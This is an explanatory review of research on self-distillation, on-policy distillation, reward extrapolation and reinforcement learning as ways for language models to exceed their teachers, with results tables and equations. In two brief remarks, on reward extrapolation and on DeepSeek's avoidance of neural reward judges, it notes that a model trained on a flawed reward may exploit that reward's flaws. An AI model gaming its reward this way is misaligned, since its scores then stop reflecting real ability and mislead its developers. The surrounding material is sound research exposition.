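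The strongest evidence that a student can help build a teacher better than any person comes from a game in which the program can use the rules to determine exactly which position follows each move and who has won at the end. The search could therefore test moves using very few resources and was never wrong about the result. A language model writing an essay or planning an experiment has no comparable way to test its choices.

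### Learning from answers that turned out right

Many school problems come with an answer key, which is enough for a simpler loop. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied one to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They wanted the model to write out its reasoning before answering, but they had only a handful of examples of written reasoning and thousands of questions with just the final answers.

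Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J as its own teacher, with a filter to remove its failures. The model first wrote out reasoning and an answer for every question in the training set. They fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then had the improved model attempt all the questions again. In each round, they restarted the fine-tuning from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting.

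This version stops improving once the model can't solve any new questions, because it learns nothing from the ones it fails. Zelikman and colleagues added a step called *rationalisation*. When the model failed, they put the correct answer in the prompt and asked for reasoning that led to it. If a question asks where grapes go just before the checkout, it is easier to explain why "grocery cart" is right than to choose it from five options. They then removed the hint and trained the model as if it had produced the reasoning without it.

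On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the model reached 72.5%. That was 35.9 percentage points higher than GPT-J with worked examples in its prompt and 12.5 points higher than GPT-J fine-tuned to give answers directly. It nearly matched a fine-tuned model 30 times its size, which scored 73.0%. On sums of numbers with up to five digits, GPT-J began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums and reached 89.5% overall after 16 rounds. Training on the answers alone gave 76.3%.

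The filter checks only the final answer. With five options, a model can choose the right one through bad reasoning, which then goes into the training data. Rationalisation makes this more likely, because the model is given the correct answer before it writes its reasoning. STaR also keeps or rejects each solution as a whole, so if one step out of twenty is wrong, the filter doesn't identify which one.

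### Correcting the student token by token

*On-policy self-distillation* also uses a hint, but to grade the student's own text. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a single language model as both student and teacher. The student's prompt contains only a problem, such as finding the derivative of $3x^2 + 2x - 5$ at $x = 2$. The teacher's prompt adds a reference solution, which derives $6x + 2$ and then 14, and asks for a fresh attempt.

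The teacher never writes that attempt. The student writes an answer, and both versions of the model then assign probabilities to each next token along it. If the student writes $3x$ where it needed $6x$, the teacher will probably have given "6" a much higher probability at that point, and training moves the student towards the teacher. With $y^\star$ for the reference solution and $\pi_0$ for a frozen copy of the original model, the loss is

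$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^\star),\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y^\star, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

This is on-policy distillation with forward KL, and the teacher's only advantage is the solution in its prompt. Zhao and colleagues also tried reverse KL, which did much worse. On one competition, the smallest model rose from 36.7% to 41.1% after 100 steps with forward KL but fell to 35.0% with reverse KL.

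The paper compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions and with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning that makes several attempts at each problem and favours those that score above average. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three mathematics competitions for Qwen3 models of three sizes.

| Model size | Before training | Fine-tuned on solutions | GRPO, best result | Self-distillation, after 100 steps | Self-distillation, best result |
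|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| 4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The smallest model gained a lot and the others only a little. Picking each method's best result by its test score inflates the results of both, and after a fixed 100 steps the 4B model had gained almost nothing. Self-distillation's clearer advantage is that it needs less sampling. It made one attempt of about 1,000 tokens per problem, while GRPO made eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each.

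The same solutions made every model worse when it copied them directly. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' concise style, which led the models to reason too briefly in the test. When only the teacher had the solutions, the student could use their content while writing in its own way.

But these solutions came from OpenThoughts, which a stronger reasoning model had produced. Self-distillation removes the need to run a stronger model during training, but the knowledge the student gained in this experiment may still have come from one.

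The method can also fail. Zhao and colleagues found that the largest disagreements between teacher and student were often about style, such as the words that link reasoning steps, rather than mathematics. These words dominated the training, and the smallest model's performance eventually collapsed. Capping how much any one word could contribute to the loss prevented this. One possible reason for the collapse is that a teacher with the solution in its prompt has no need to hesitate or double-check, while a student without it may need to do both. Copying the teacher's confidence could therefore harm the student.

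### Feedback in place of a solution

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses no outside solutions. The student writes a program, the computer runs it, and the resulting error message or failed test goes into the teacher's prompt. If another of the student's attempts succeeded, the prompt includes that attempt too. The teacher then grades the original program token by token.

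In one example, the task is to write a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is that $n$ should not be included. With this feedback, the model's predictions differ from the original program only at the few tokens that set the end of the range. GRPO would have lowered the probability of every token in the failed program by the same amount.

Hübotter and colleagues tested the method on 131 recent programming problems with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after self-distillation. In a variant closer to STaR, the teacher wrote new programs and the student learned to copy the successful ones. The student then solved 42.7%, so most of the advantage over GRPO came from correcting the student's own text. However, as the paper describes it, the model trained on the same problems it was scored on,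 using a random half of the tests. The scores therefore don't show how well it would do on new problems.

Other experiments, on science questions and choosing software tools, did use separate test questions. These tasks had no error messages, so the only help was a successful attempt at the same question. Self-distillation averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, although GRPO did better in biology.

In the programming experiment, the student also surpassed its first teacher. That teacher, the untrained model with feedback, solved 42.5% of the problems when it wrote new answers. After 60 training steps, the student solved 48.3% without feedback. This is partly because the help changes during training. The student makes new attempts, receives new error messages and sometimes finds a correct solution that the teacher can use for the student's other attempts.

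The teacher's weights could change too, and Hübotter and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. A teacher that always used the student's latest weights made training unstable, and the student's best score was 36.1%. The best score was 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the start, and 49.3% with one whose weights moved about 1% of the way towards the student's at each step. A related method that kept the teacher close to the original model reached 50.6%. A teacher that always matches the student can fail because it repeats the errors the student has just learned instead of correcting them. Updating the teacher slowly avoids this, but it improved only slightly on a frozen teacher in these experiments.

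The loop also depends on the model being able to use the help, since a model that can't understand an error message doesn't become a better teacher by seeing it. Self-distillation's advantage over GRPO was large for the bigger Qwen3 models and slight for the smaller ones. With an older Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, self-distillation did worse than GRPO.

A model can learn from error messages before its first success, which gives them an advantage over an answer key or a pass mark. Hübotter and colleagues used such feedback on problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. When the model trained on the feedback from each failure, it found solutions in about a third as many attempts as it needed with repeated sampling.

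### When the solution is for a different problem

All these explanations assume that the teacher is better because it has extra information about the problem. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* They repeated Zhao's procedure but replaced the reference solution with a different mathematics problem and its solution, and told the teacher that this was not a hint.

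The unrelated solution did better in eight of nine comparisons, across three models and three competitions, which suggests that the gains did not come from the solution's content. The table shows the scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Solution in the teacher's prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.5 | 21.0 | 11.8 |
| To the same problem | 45.0 | 32.2 | 16.2 |
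| To a different problem | 55.8 | 42.9 | 25.6 |

Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a worked example changes how the teacher writes, including how it lays out its reasoning and when it stops, and that the student learns these habits. The choice of example still mattered. On an algebra test, problems from other areas of mathematics worked about as well as algebra problems, but physics problems lowered accuracy and left many answers repeating endlessly.

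Another experiment explains part of the smallest model's gain. Qwen3 models can either answer directly or reason at length first. As in Zhao's setup, the smallest student practised in the direct mode while its teacher graded in the reasoning mode. The student improved even when the teacher was given no solution, so it must have learned at least partly from the difference in mode.

When student and teacher both used the direct mode, a 4-billion-parameter student's score on one competition fell from 23.2% to 1.2% after training with a teacher that had no more information than the student. One might have expected almost no change, so the training procedure was doing something other than passing on knowledge. When the teacher's prompt included the final answer but no worked solution, the score fell only to 18.7%. A worked solution made a real difference in this setting.

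The table's starting scores come from the direct mode, so they understate what the model could already do when it reasoned at length. In Zhao's experiments, which tested models in the reasoning mode, an untrained Qwen3 model of the same size scored 75.8% on AIME 2024. Training with an unrelated solution raised the direct-mode score only to 55.8%. Much of this gain may come from recovering an existing ability, as in some of the weak-teacher experiments.

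This weakens the evidence from language models, but not the results for Hex or Go, where search found moves that the network would not have chosen. A student that improves after learning from a better-informed copy of itself may not have learned the extra information. Showing that it has requires a comparison in which the information given to the copy is irrelevant, and Zhao's original comparisons with fine-tuning and GRPO did not include one.

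### Merging specialists trained from one model

Reinforcement learning is another way to make a teacher from the student. A trainer can train several copies of one model, each in a different field with rewards suited to it. Each copy becomes a specialist that is better than the original in its field. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives the specialist new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable, but either way it is a stronger teacher in that field.

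The trainer then combines the specialists by on-policy distillation. The original model answers a mixture of prompts, and the mathematics specialist grades its mathematics while the programming specialist grades its code. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits earlier work from the same year with showing that this can combine the specialists' abilities in one model with almost no loss.

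This avoids the problem of demonstrators A and B, because the trainer decided what each specialist would practise and so knows which one to copy on each prompt. The merged student can beat every specialist on a mixed test even if it is no better than each specialist in that specialist's own field. Each specialist also shares the student's architecture and starting weights, so the student should be able to represent what the specialist does.

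### A student that outgrows a fixed teacher

Once a student becomes better than a fixed teacher, further on-policy distillation lowers its performance toward the teacher's, as it would with a weak teacher. Yang and colleagues looked for a way to keep the target ahead of the student, and started by rewriting the loss.

Take any third model as a reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the student before training. Minimising the reverse KL divergence from the student to the teacher $\pi_T$ is the same as maximising

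$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

because the two terms containing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel. The first part acts as a reward for text that the teacher finds more probable than the reference does. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference. Distillation is therefore a kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward and the penalty have equal weight.

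Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a number $\lambda$. The best policy is then, up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one,

$$\log \pi = \log \pi_T + (\lambda - 1)\,(\log \pi_T - \log \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the student copies the teacher. With a smaller value, it ends up between the reference and the teacher. With a larger value, it goes past the teacher in the same direction, which is called *reward extrapolation*.

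Suppose a proof has two possible next steps. The original model gives the right one a probability of 40%, and reinforcement learning has raised this to 60% in the specialist. With $\lambda = 2$, the student's target for that step is 77%. But if reinforcement learning had lowered the probability from 60% to 40%, the target would be 23% with the same $\lambda$.

This is the same arithmetic that Yu and colleagues used with pairs of small models, except that the difference is now between a specialist and the model it came from. There is also a good reason to expect the direction to be useful. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If a specialist has fully optimised a reward $r$ with a penalty of strength $\beta$, its policy is

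$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Extrapolating replaces $r/\beta$ with $\lambda r/\beta$. The student ends up where the specialist would have if the penalty had been $\lambda$ times weaker. It can beat the specialist without any new information because the specialist had not fully optimized the reward. If the reward was flawed, the student will also exploit the flaws more than the specialist did.

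Yang and colleagues tested this on four mathematics and three programming benchmarks, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and specialists trained from it. They compared reward extrapolation with fine-tuning on the specialists' answers, standard on-policy distillation, and weight extrapolation. Only reward extrapolation produced a single student that consistently beat all the specialists.

Extrapolation also improved on standard distillation when the teacher was a larger model with 30 billion parameters. Here, the difference between the teacher and the original student reflects their sizes and training histories as well as what the teacher learned from rewards. Yang and colleagues got better results when the reference was the teacher before its reinforcement learning. That version is not always available, and training takes more compute when a second large model has to run.

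However large $\lambda$ is, the target stays fixed as long as the teacher and the reference do, so a student that reaches it has nothing more to learn from that pair. Further progress would require another round, with new specialists trained from the merged student, which would help only if the rewards still separated better attempts from worse ones.

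## How much ability a stronger teacher passes on

The methods in the last two sections try to do without a stronger teacher, so they have to make up for whatever ability it would have passed on. In early measurements, students picked up a strong teacher's style and little else. Results improved greatly once teachers wrote out their reasoning, although a strong teacher can still make its student worse.

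### Copying ChatGPT's answers

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, developers began fine-tuning open models on its answers. Some said their models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT, and the developers of one, Vicuna, put it at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea by training GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations that users had posted online.

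About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitations did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes worse, and training them on more imitation data didn't help.

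The crowd workers were responding to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before training and 81% after training on the full dataset. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt was also a list 83% of the time. The share of LLaMA's answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a question about two reinforcement learning algorithms, the imitation model produced the same opening paragraph, list and closing summary as ChatGPT, but the content was wrong in a way that someone without expertise in the subject could easily miss.

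Imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of facts found in Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of benchmark questions each model answered correctly.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
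| 6,000 targeted questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the targeted questions closed 7 of the 11 points between it and the larger model. The student probably didn't learn many new facts from them, since 6,000 examples can cover only a small part of Wikipedia. An answer also counts as correct on the benchmark only if it matches the reference exactly, so some of the gain may come from learning to answer in a few words. Training on the conversations may have lowered the score partly by teaching the student to answer at length. Gudibande and colleagues attribute such losses to a conflict between the conversational data and the benchmarks.

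"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concludes that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use what it knows. Using a larger base model raised scores far more than adding imitation data did. The paper suggests that a weak model would need a dataset closer in scale to the one used for pretraining to match ChatGPT broadly by imitation. It also warns that training a model on answers its own knowledge doesn't support may teach it to guess.

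### Copying the reasoning

Most of ChatGPT's answers gave a result with little of the reasoning behind it. Before they answer, reasoning models write a long *trace* in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes abandon it for another. Training on these traces shows the student how the teacher gets to the answer, including how it recovers from mistakes.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, describes six students of this kind. DeepSeek used R1 to produce 800,000 samples and fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models on them, without reinforcement learning afterwards. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AIME (a school mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

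| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
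| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

None of the students matched R1, but they came much closer to their teacher than the imitations of ChatGPT had. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but trailed it by 16 points in both science and programming. A model of that size can store fewer facts, and a reasoning trace for one question can't supply the facts the student needs for a different one.

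DeepSeek trained one small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to a study published in July 2026 and reported by Hindustan Times. These scores don't show how much of the gain required a teacher, because the model might also have improved by practising with an answer key.

DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a stronger teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The distilled version of the model scored 26 points higher on AIME, 17 higher in programming and 7 higher in science. On MATH-500, an easier mathematics test than AIME, the distilled version scored 94.3 and the other 91.6. This comparison is the most direct measurement of what a model of that size loses when it has no stronger teacher.

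The comparison leaves out the training needed to create the teacher, which included large-scale reinforcement learning. It also covers only one reinforcement learning method on one model. But smaller models seem to need a teacher even more. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME results of models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and their answers grew longer and more repetitive. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% with reinforcement learning, while the distilled Qwen model of the same size reached 55.5%.

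### What a student gets from a trace

A student may need very few reasoning traces. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) cites s1-32B, which was trained on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces and beat OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources* (2026), a model distilled from fewer than 920 examples outperformed versions of the same base model trained by reinforcement learning alone. The distilled model's answers contained many more logical connectives and many more phrases that sound like a person thinking aloud. It also tried more approaches to a problem and commented more often on its own progress.

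Like the models that Rahman and colleagues trained on eight problems, these students must already have known most of what they needed. That agrees with Gudibande and colleagues' view of fine-tuning, but the results also show that they underestimated how much a small dataset could draw out of a model. Since their experiments, teachers had begun to write out their reasoning, and the students were newer base models with more mathematics in their pretraining. Comparing the old and new results doesn't show how much each change contributed.

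Even failed traces can be useful. Trainers usually discard traces that end in a wrong answer, but *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2026) also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student to make such traces less likely. With 131,000 traces, the student reached 83.1% on MATH-500, about the same as DeepSeek's distilled model of that size, which had learned from 800,000.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a more controlled internal test of how much the traces themselves contribute. OpenAI's products show users a summary of the model's reasoning and hide the exact text, and the experiment tested whether this limits how much cyber capability another model can pick up. OpenAI fine-tuned copies of one pretrained student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive security. One copy was trained on the final answers, reasoning summaries and software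 tool use that a user would normally see. The other was also trained on the exact reasoning.

OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning, the student that had seen the exact reasoning usually did better than the other student. Both then went through further training, which Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies as reinforcement learning. After that, the student that had seen the exact reasoning led only when both could use the largest amount of computation tested for each answer, and the other student did better with less.

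OpenAI takes the result as evidence that hiding the traces can limit the transfer of dangerous skills, but the experiment gives only modest support for this conclusion. If the second student could make up most of the difference through practice, then either the summaries and tool use contained much of the useful information or the student could work out the missing reasoning for itself. OpenAI also reports that a newer model reduced the success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning from 54.0% to 0.2%, but this measures how well the traces are hidden rather than how much a student can learn from them. The company has a commercial interest in keeping its traces private.

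Research on on-policy distillation suggests that the beginning of a trace matters most. *Fast and Effective On-Policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) found that the teacher's corrections carried more information near the start of an answer, and that even a short opening written by the teacher made the student much more likely to get the answer right. On-policy distillation takes a lot of computation for reasoning models because their answers are so long. The paper found that stopping the student early and grading its partial answer worked as well as grading whole answers, and cut training computation by a factor of 2 to 40. One plausible explanation is that the opening usually determines the student's approach, and that the student can often carry out a good approach once it has started on one.

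### Strong teachers that make students worse

A reasoning trace that suits a large model may be too difficult for a small one to learn from. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small students did better with shorter and simpler reasoning than with a strong model's long traces. Mixing long and short traces, or traces from larger and smaller teachers, worked better than using either kind alone. Lu and Liu found something similar in pretraining, where their strongest teacher did not improve benchmark scores the most.

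Training on a stronger model's text can also damage abilities unrelated to the text. In May 2026, researchers fine-tuned several models on other models' answers to ordinary chat prompts, then tested the students on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. The students mostly kept their ability to follow instructions and answer multiple-choice questions, but some became much worse at mathematics, especially at problems that needed a lot of reasoning. Qwen models lost ability even when the teacher was Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both stronger models. Weaker teachers tended to do more harm, but the trend across all teacher-student pairs predicted a substantial loss even when the teacher was exactly as good as the student.

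The researchers think the students had picked up a style of reasoning they were bad at using. For example, Qwen models normally use a lot of formatting in their mathematics, but they stopped after learning from a small Llama model. To see whether the damage was general, the researchers trained students on both their own earlier answers, labelled as one mode, and the teacher's answers, labelled as another. The students did worse only in the teacher's mode. A little training on their own earlier chat answers usually restored their performance in mathematics quickly, even though those answers were unrelated to the test problems. Training on lists of numbers written by the teacher, which contain no reasoning to imitate, did much less harm than training on its chat answers.

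The abilities therefore seem to have survived, at least in most cases. Recovery was not always complete, since a damaged student given 64 attempts at each problem came closer to its original performance without reaching it. The researchers say each piece of evidence for their explanation is weak by itself.

This helps to explain why DeepSeek's students gained so much from copying while the students in the later experiments lost ability. DeepSeek's students had 800,000 samples, many of them showing how to reason through problems like those in the tests. The later students saw only general chat, so they learned to write like the teacher but not to solve problems as it does. This could also explain why Zhao and colleagues' Qwen models got worse when they copied a strong model's concise solutions.

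On-policy distillation avoids some of this, because the student writes in its own style. But it depends on the teacher to recognise good reasoning in text that the teacher would not have written. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, tested how well teachers do this. They had small Gemma and Qwen models make 16 attempts at each question, then measured how strongly on-policy distillation would discourage each attempt $y$ at a question $x$:

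$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_T(y \mid x)}$$

The number is high when the student assigns an attempt a much higher probability than the teacher does. A reliable teacher should give wrong attempts higher numbers than right ones. The table shows how often two teachers did the reverse for a Qwen student with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Questions | 8B teacher | 32B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 36.7% | 31.9% |
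| Mathematics (two sets) | 36.3% and 39.0% | 34.7% and 37.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 47.6% | 50.4% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level) | 59.7% | 65.6% |

On the graduate-level questions, both teachers were wrong more than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance, and the larger teacher did worse than the smaller one. These error rates may overstate the problem, because the measure adds up disagreements over a whole attempt. A long correct attempt can therefore score worse than a short wrong one even if the teacher scores the correct reasoning higher at most steps. But ordinary on-policy distillation adds up the same disagreements, so the student would still receive the misleading correction.

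Zhan and colleagues also found that much of the disagreement between teacher and student was over common words such as "the" in places where neither model was likely to use them. Each difference is tiny, but together they can outweigh the few disagreements that matter. In mathematics, the two models agree on most tokens and differ mainly where the reasoning could go in more than one direction.

Zhan and colleagues then changed the teacher instead of the loss. They trained it further with reinforcement learning on its own task, adding a reward for staying close to a model that resembled the student. Students of these teachers did better than students trained by ordinary fine-tuning or distillation. When the teacher was instead rewarded for moving away from the student, it still performed well on the task, but its students' performance collapsed. A teacher's score is therefore a poor guide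 to how much a particular student will learn from it.

### How much depends on the student

DeepSeek's students all learned from the same 800,000 samples, so differences in their scores show what each student contributed. The AIME score rises by 44 points between the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, more than the 26 points that separated distillation from reinforcement learning on the larger model. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly better on AIME than a Llama model more than twice its size, though the Llama model did better on the science questions. Rahman and colleagues' experiments with weak supervision also favoured Qwen in mathematics, so the difference probably comes from what the two families learned in pretraining.

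Ways of working, such as checking steps or trying a second approach, seem to be the easiest thing for a teacher to pass on. A few hundred good examples can be enough to teach them to a capable student, and this can raise its scores a great deal if it already knows the subject. Facts are harder to pass on, because the student has to see each one or be able to infer it. The evidence is less clear for difficult skills that the student's pretraining barely covered, because almost all the large gains come from mathematics and programming, which newer base models had practised heavily before they were trained on a teacher's outputs.

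A model can also gain reasoning ability without a stronger teacher. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1, from a large base model using reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers and no demonstrations of reasoning. Its score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, higher than any of the distilled students reached. R1-Zero's base model, about 20 times the size of the 32-billion-parameter model, got past 70% without the stronger teacher that the smaller model needed. DeepSeek concluded that distillation takes less compute than reinforcement learning to improve a small model, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

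## Whether reward can replace the missing teacher

R1-Zero learned to solve competition problems from a reward, with no stronger model to copy. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do. If it only improves reliability, reward can't teach a model to solve problems that it couldn't sometimes solve before training.

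### Attempts that sometimes succeed

Reinforcement learning needs attempts that sometimes succeed and a way to recognise success, but nobody has to know how to solve the problem. In Go, for example, the rules determine who won, even if no person would have considered the winning moves.

The model has to find its first success by itself, which can take a great many attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is $1-(1-p)^{64}$.

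| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of any success in 64 attempts | Average number of 64-attempt batches until one contains a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 96% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.2% | 16 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0064% | 15,600 |

A demonstrator removes this cost, because one worked solution shows the model every step at once.

A batch with no successes teaches the model nothing under GRPO, the method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. GRPO makes each attempt more or less likely according to how far its reward $r_i$ is above or below the average $\bar r$ for the same problem, in units of the standard deviation $\sigma$:

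$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

If one attempt in 64 succeeds, it gets a weight of 7.9 and each failure gets −0.13, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 64 fail, every $r_i - \bar r$ is zero and the reward doesn't change the model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model therefore learns least from problems just beyond its ability.

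### A score and a poor demonstrator

Even a poor demonstrator can be useful if the student also receives a score. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang et al., 2015) showed this for dependency parsing, where a program works out which word in a sentence depends on which.

The student parses a sentence up to some decision and then tries every available action. After each one, either the demonstrator or the student finishes parsing the sentence, with equal probability. The student then learns to prefer the actions that led to the fewest errors. The demonstrator's own choice at that decision doesn't matter, because the demonstrator only helps to estimate how many errors each action leads to.

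The table shows the percentage of words that the student attached correctly, depending on who finished the sentences during training.

| Demonstrator | Demonstrator always finishes | Either finishes | Student always finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Makes only the obvious choices well | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Chooses arbitrarily | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

With the mixed method, replacing an optimal demonstrator with an arbitrary one lowered the student's score by only about one point. The results in the last column don't involve the demonstrator, so their differences are presumably noise.

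However, the score came from a collection of correctly parsed sentences and gave credit for each correct word. A student that learns only whether a long solution was right or wrong gets much less information. Chang and colleagues also proved that improving one decision at a time can be extremely slow. In the worst case, each extra decision in the task doubles the number of updates the student needs before no single change would help.

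### Training R1-Zero

DeepSeek prompted R1-Zero's base model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the right format. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to judge the reasoning, because the model might learn to exploit that network's mistakes. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

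By the end of training, DeepSeek's model scored 77.9% on AIME, well above the average for human competitors. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. The model's reasoning also grew longer, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often. DeepSeek had left out supervised fine-tuning on the theory that human solutions might limit what the model tried. People often omit the checking and backtracking that led to their answer.

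R1-Zero is strong evidence that a model can learn to reason well without a teacher during reinforcement learning, but it had already learned from people and other models in pretraining. The base model solved 15.6% of the AIME problems, so some of its attempts earned reward from the start. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many reasoning traces. Some of the web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, which may have passed on some of those models' knowledge. According to DeepSeek, pretraining enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out the good ones.

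### Whether the base model could already solve the problems

If that explanation is right, the base model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by measuring pass@k with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They gave mathematics problems, programming problems and questions about images to models before and after reinforcement learning. Most were Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

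The trained models did better on a single attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table shows the percentage of test problems it solved.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
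| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On AIME 2024, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After a separate run of reinforcement learning, it solved 19, all of which were among the original 23.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256 if it makes the model better at easy problems and worse at hard ones. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 45%. But the chance of solving the hard problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 23%, so average pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%.

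Yue and colleagues then compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics with the version that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The distilled model solved more problems than its base, however many attempts the two were given. They concluded that current reinforcement learning stays within the base model's abilities, while distillation can add new ways of reasoning from the teacher.

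The evidence that reinforcement learning adds little is stronger than the evidence that it removes abilities. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms on the competition problems, and three scored between 69.2% and 69.7% at pass@256, equal to or slightly above the base model. Scores clearly declined only when GRPO training continued for longer.

The distillation result depends on one model, which was trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 samples. The reinforcement learning runs used far fewer problems, so the comparison partly reflects how much new material each method used. Whatever the student gained from R1 was new to the student, but R1 had itself learned partly from rewards, through reinforcement learning.

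*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier supplies the reward. It found that this training improved arithmetic by changing the probabilities of the model's final outputs, while the model's internal representations of reasoning errors stayed much the same. This is consistent with Yue's sceptical account, though arithmetic is a narrow test.

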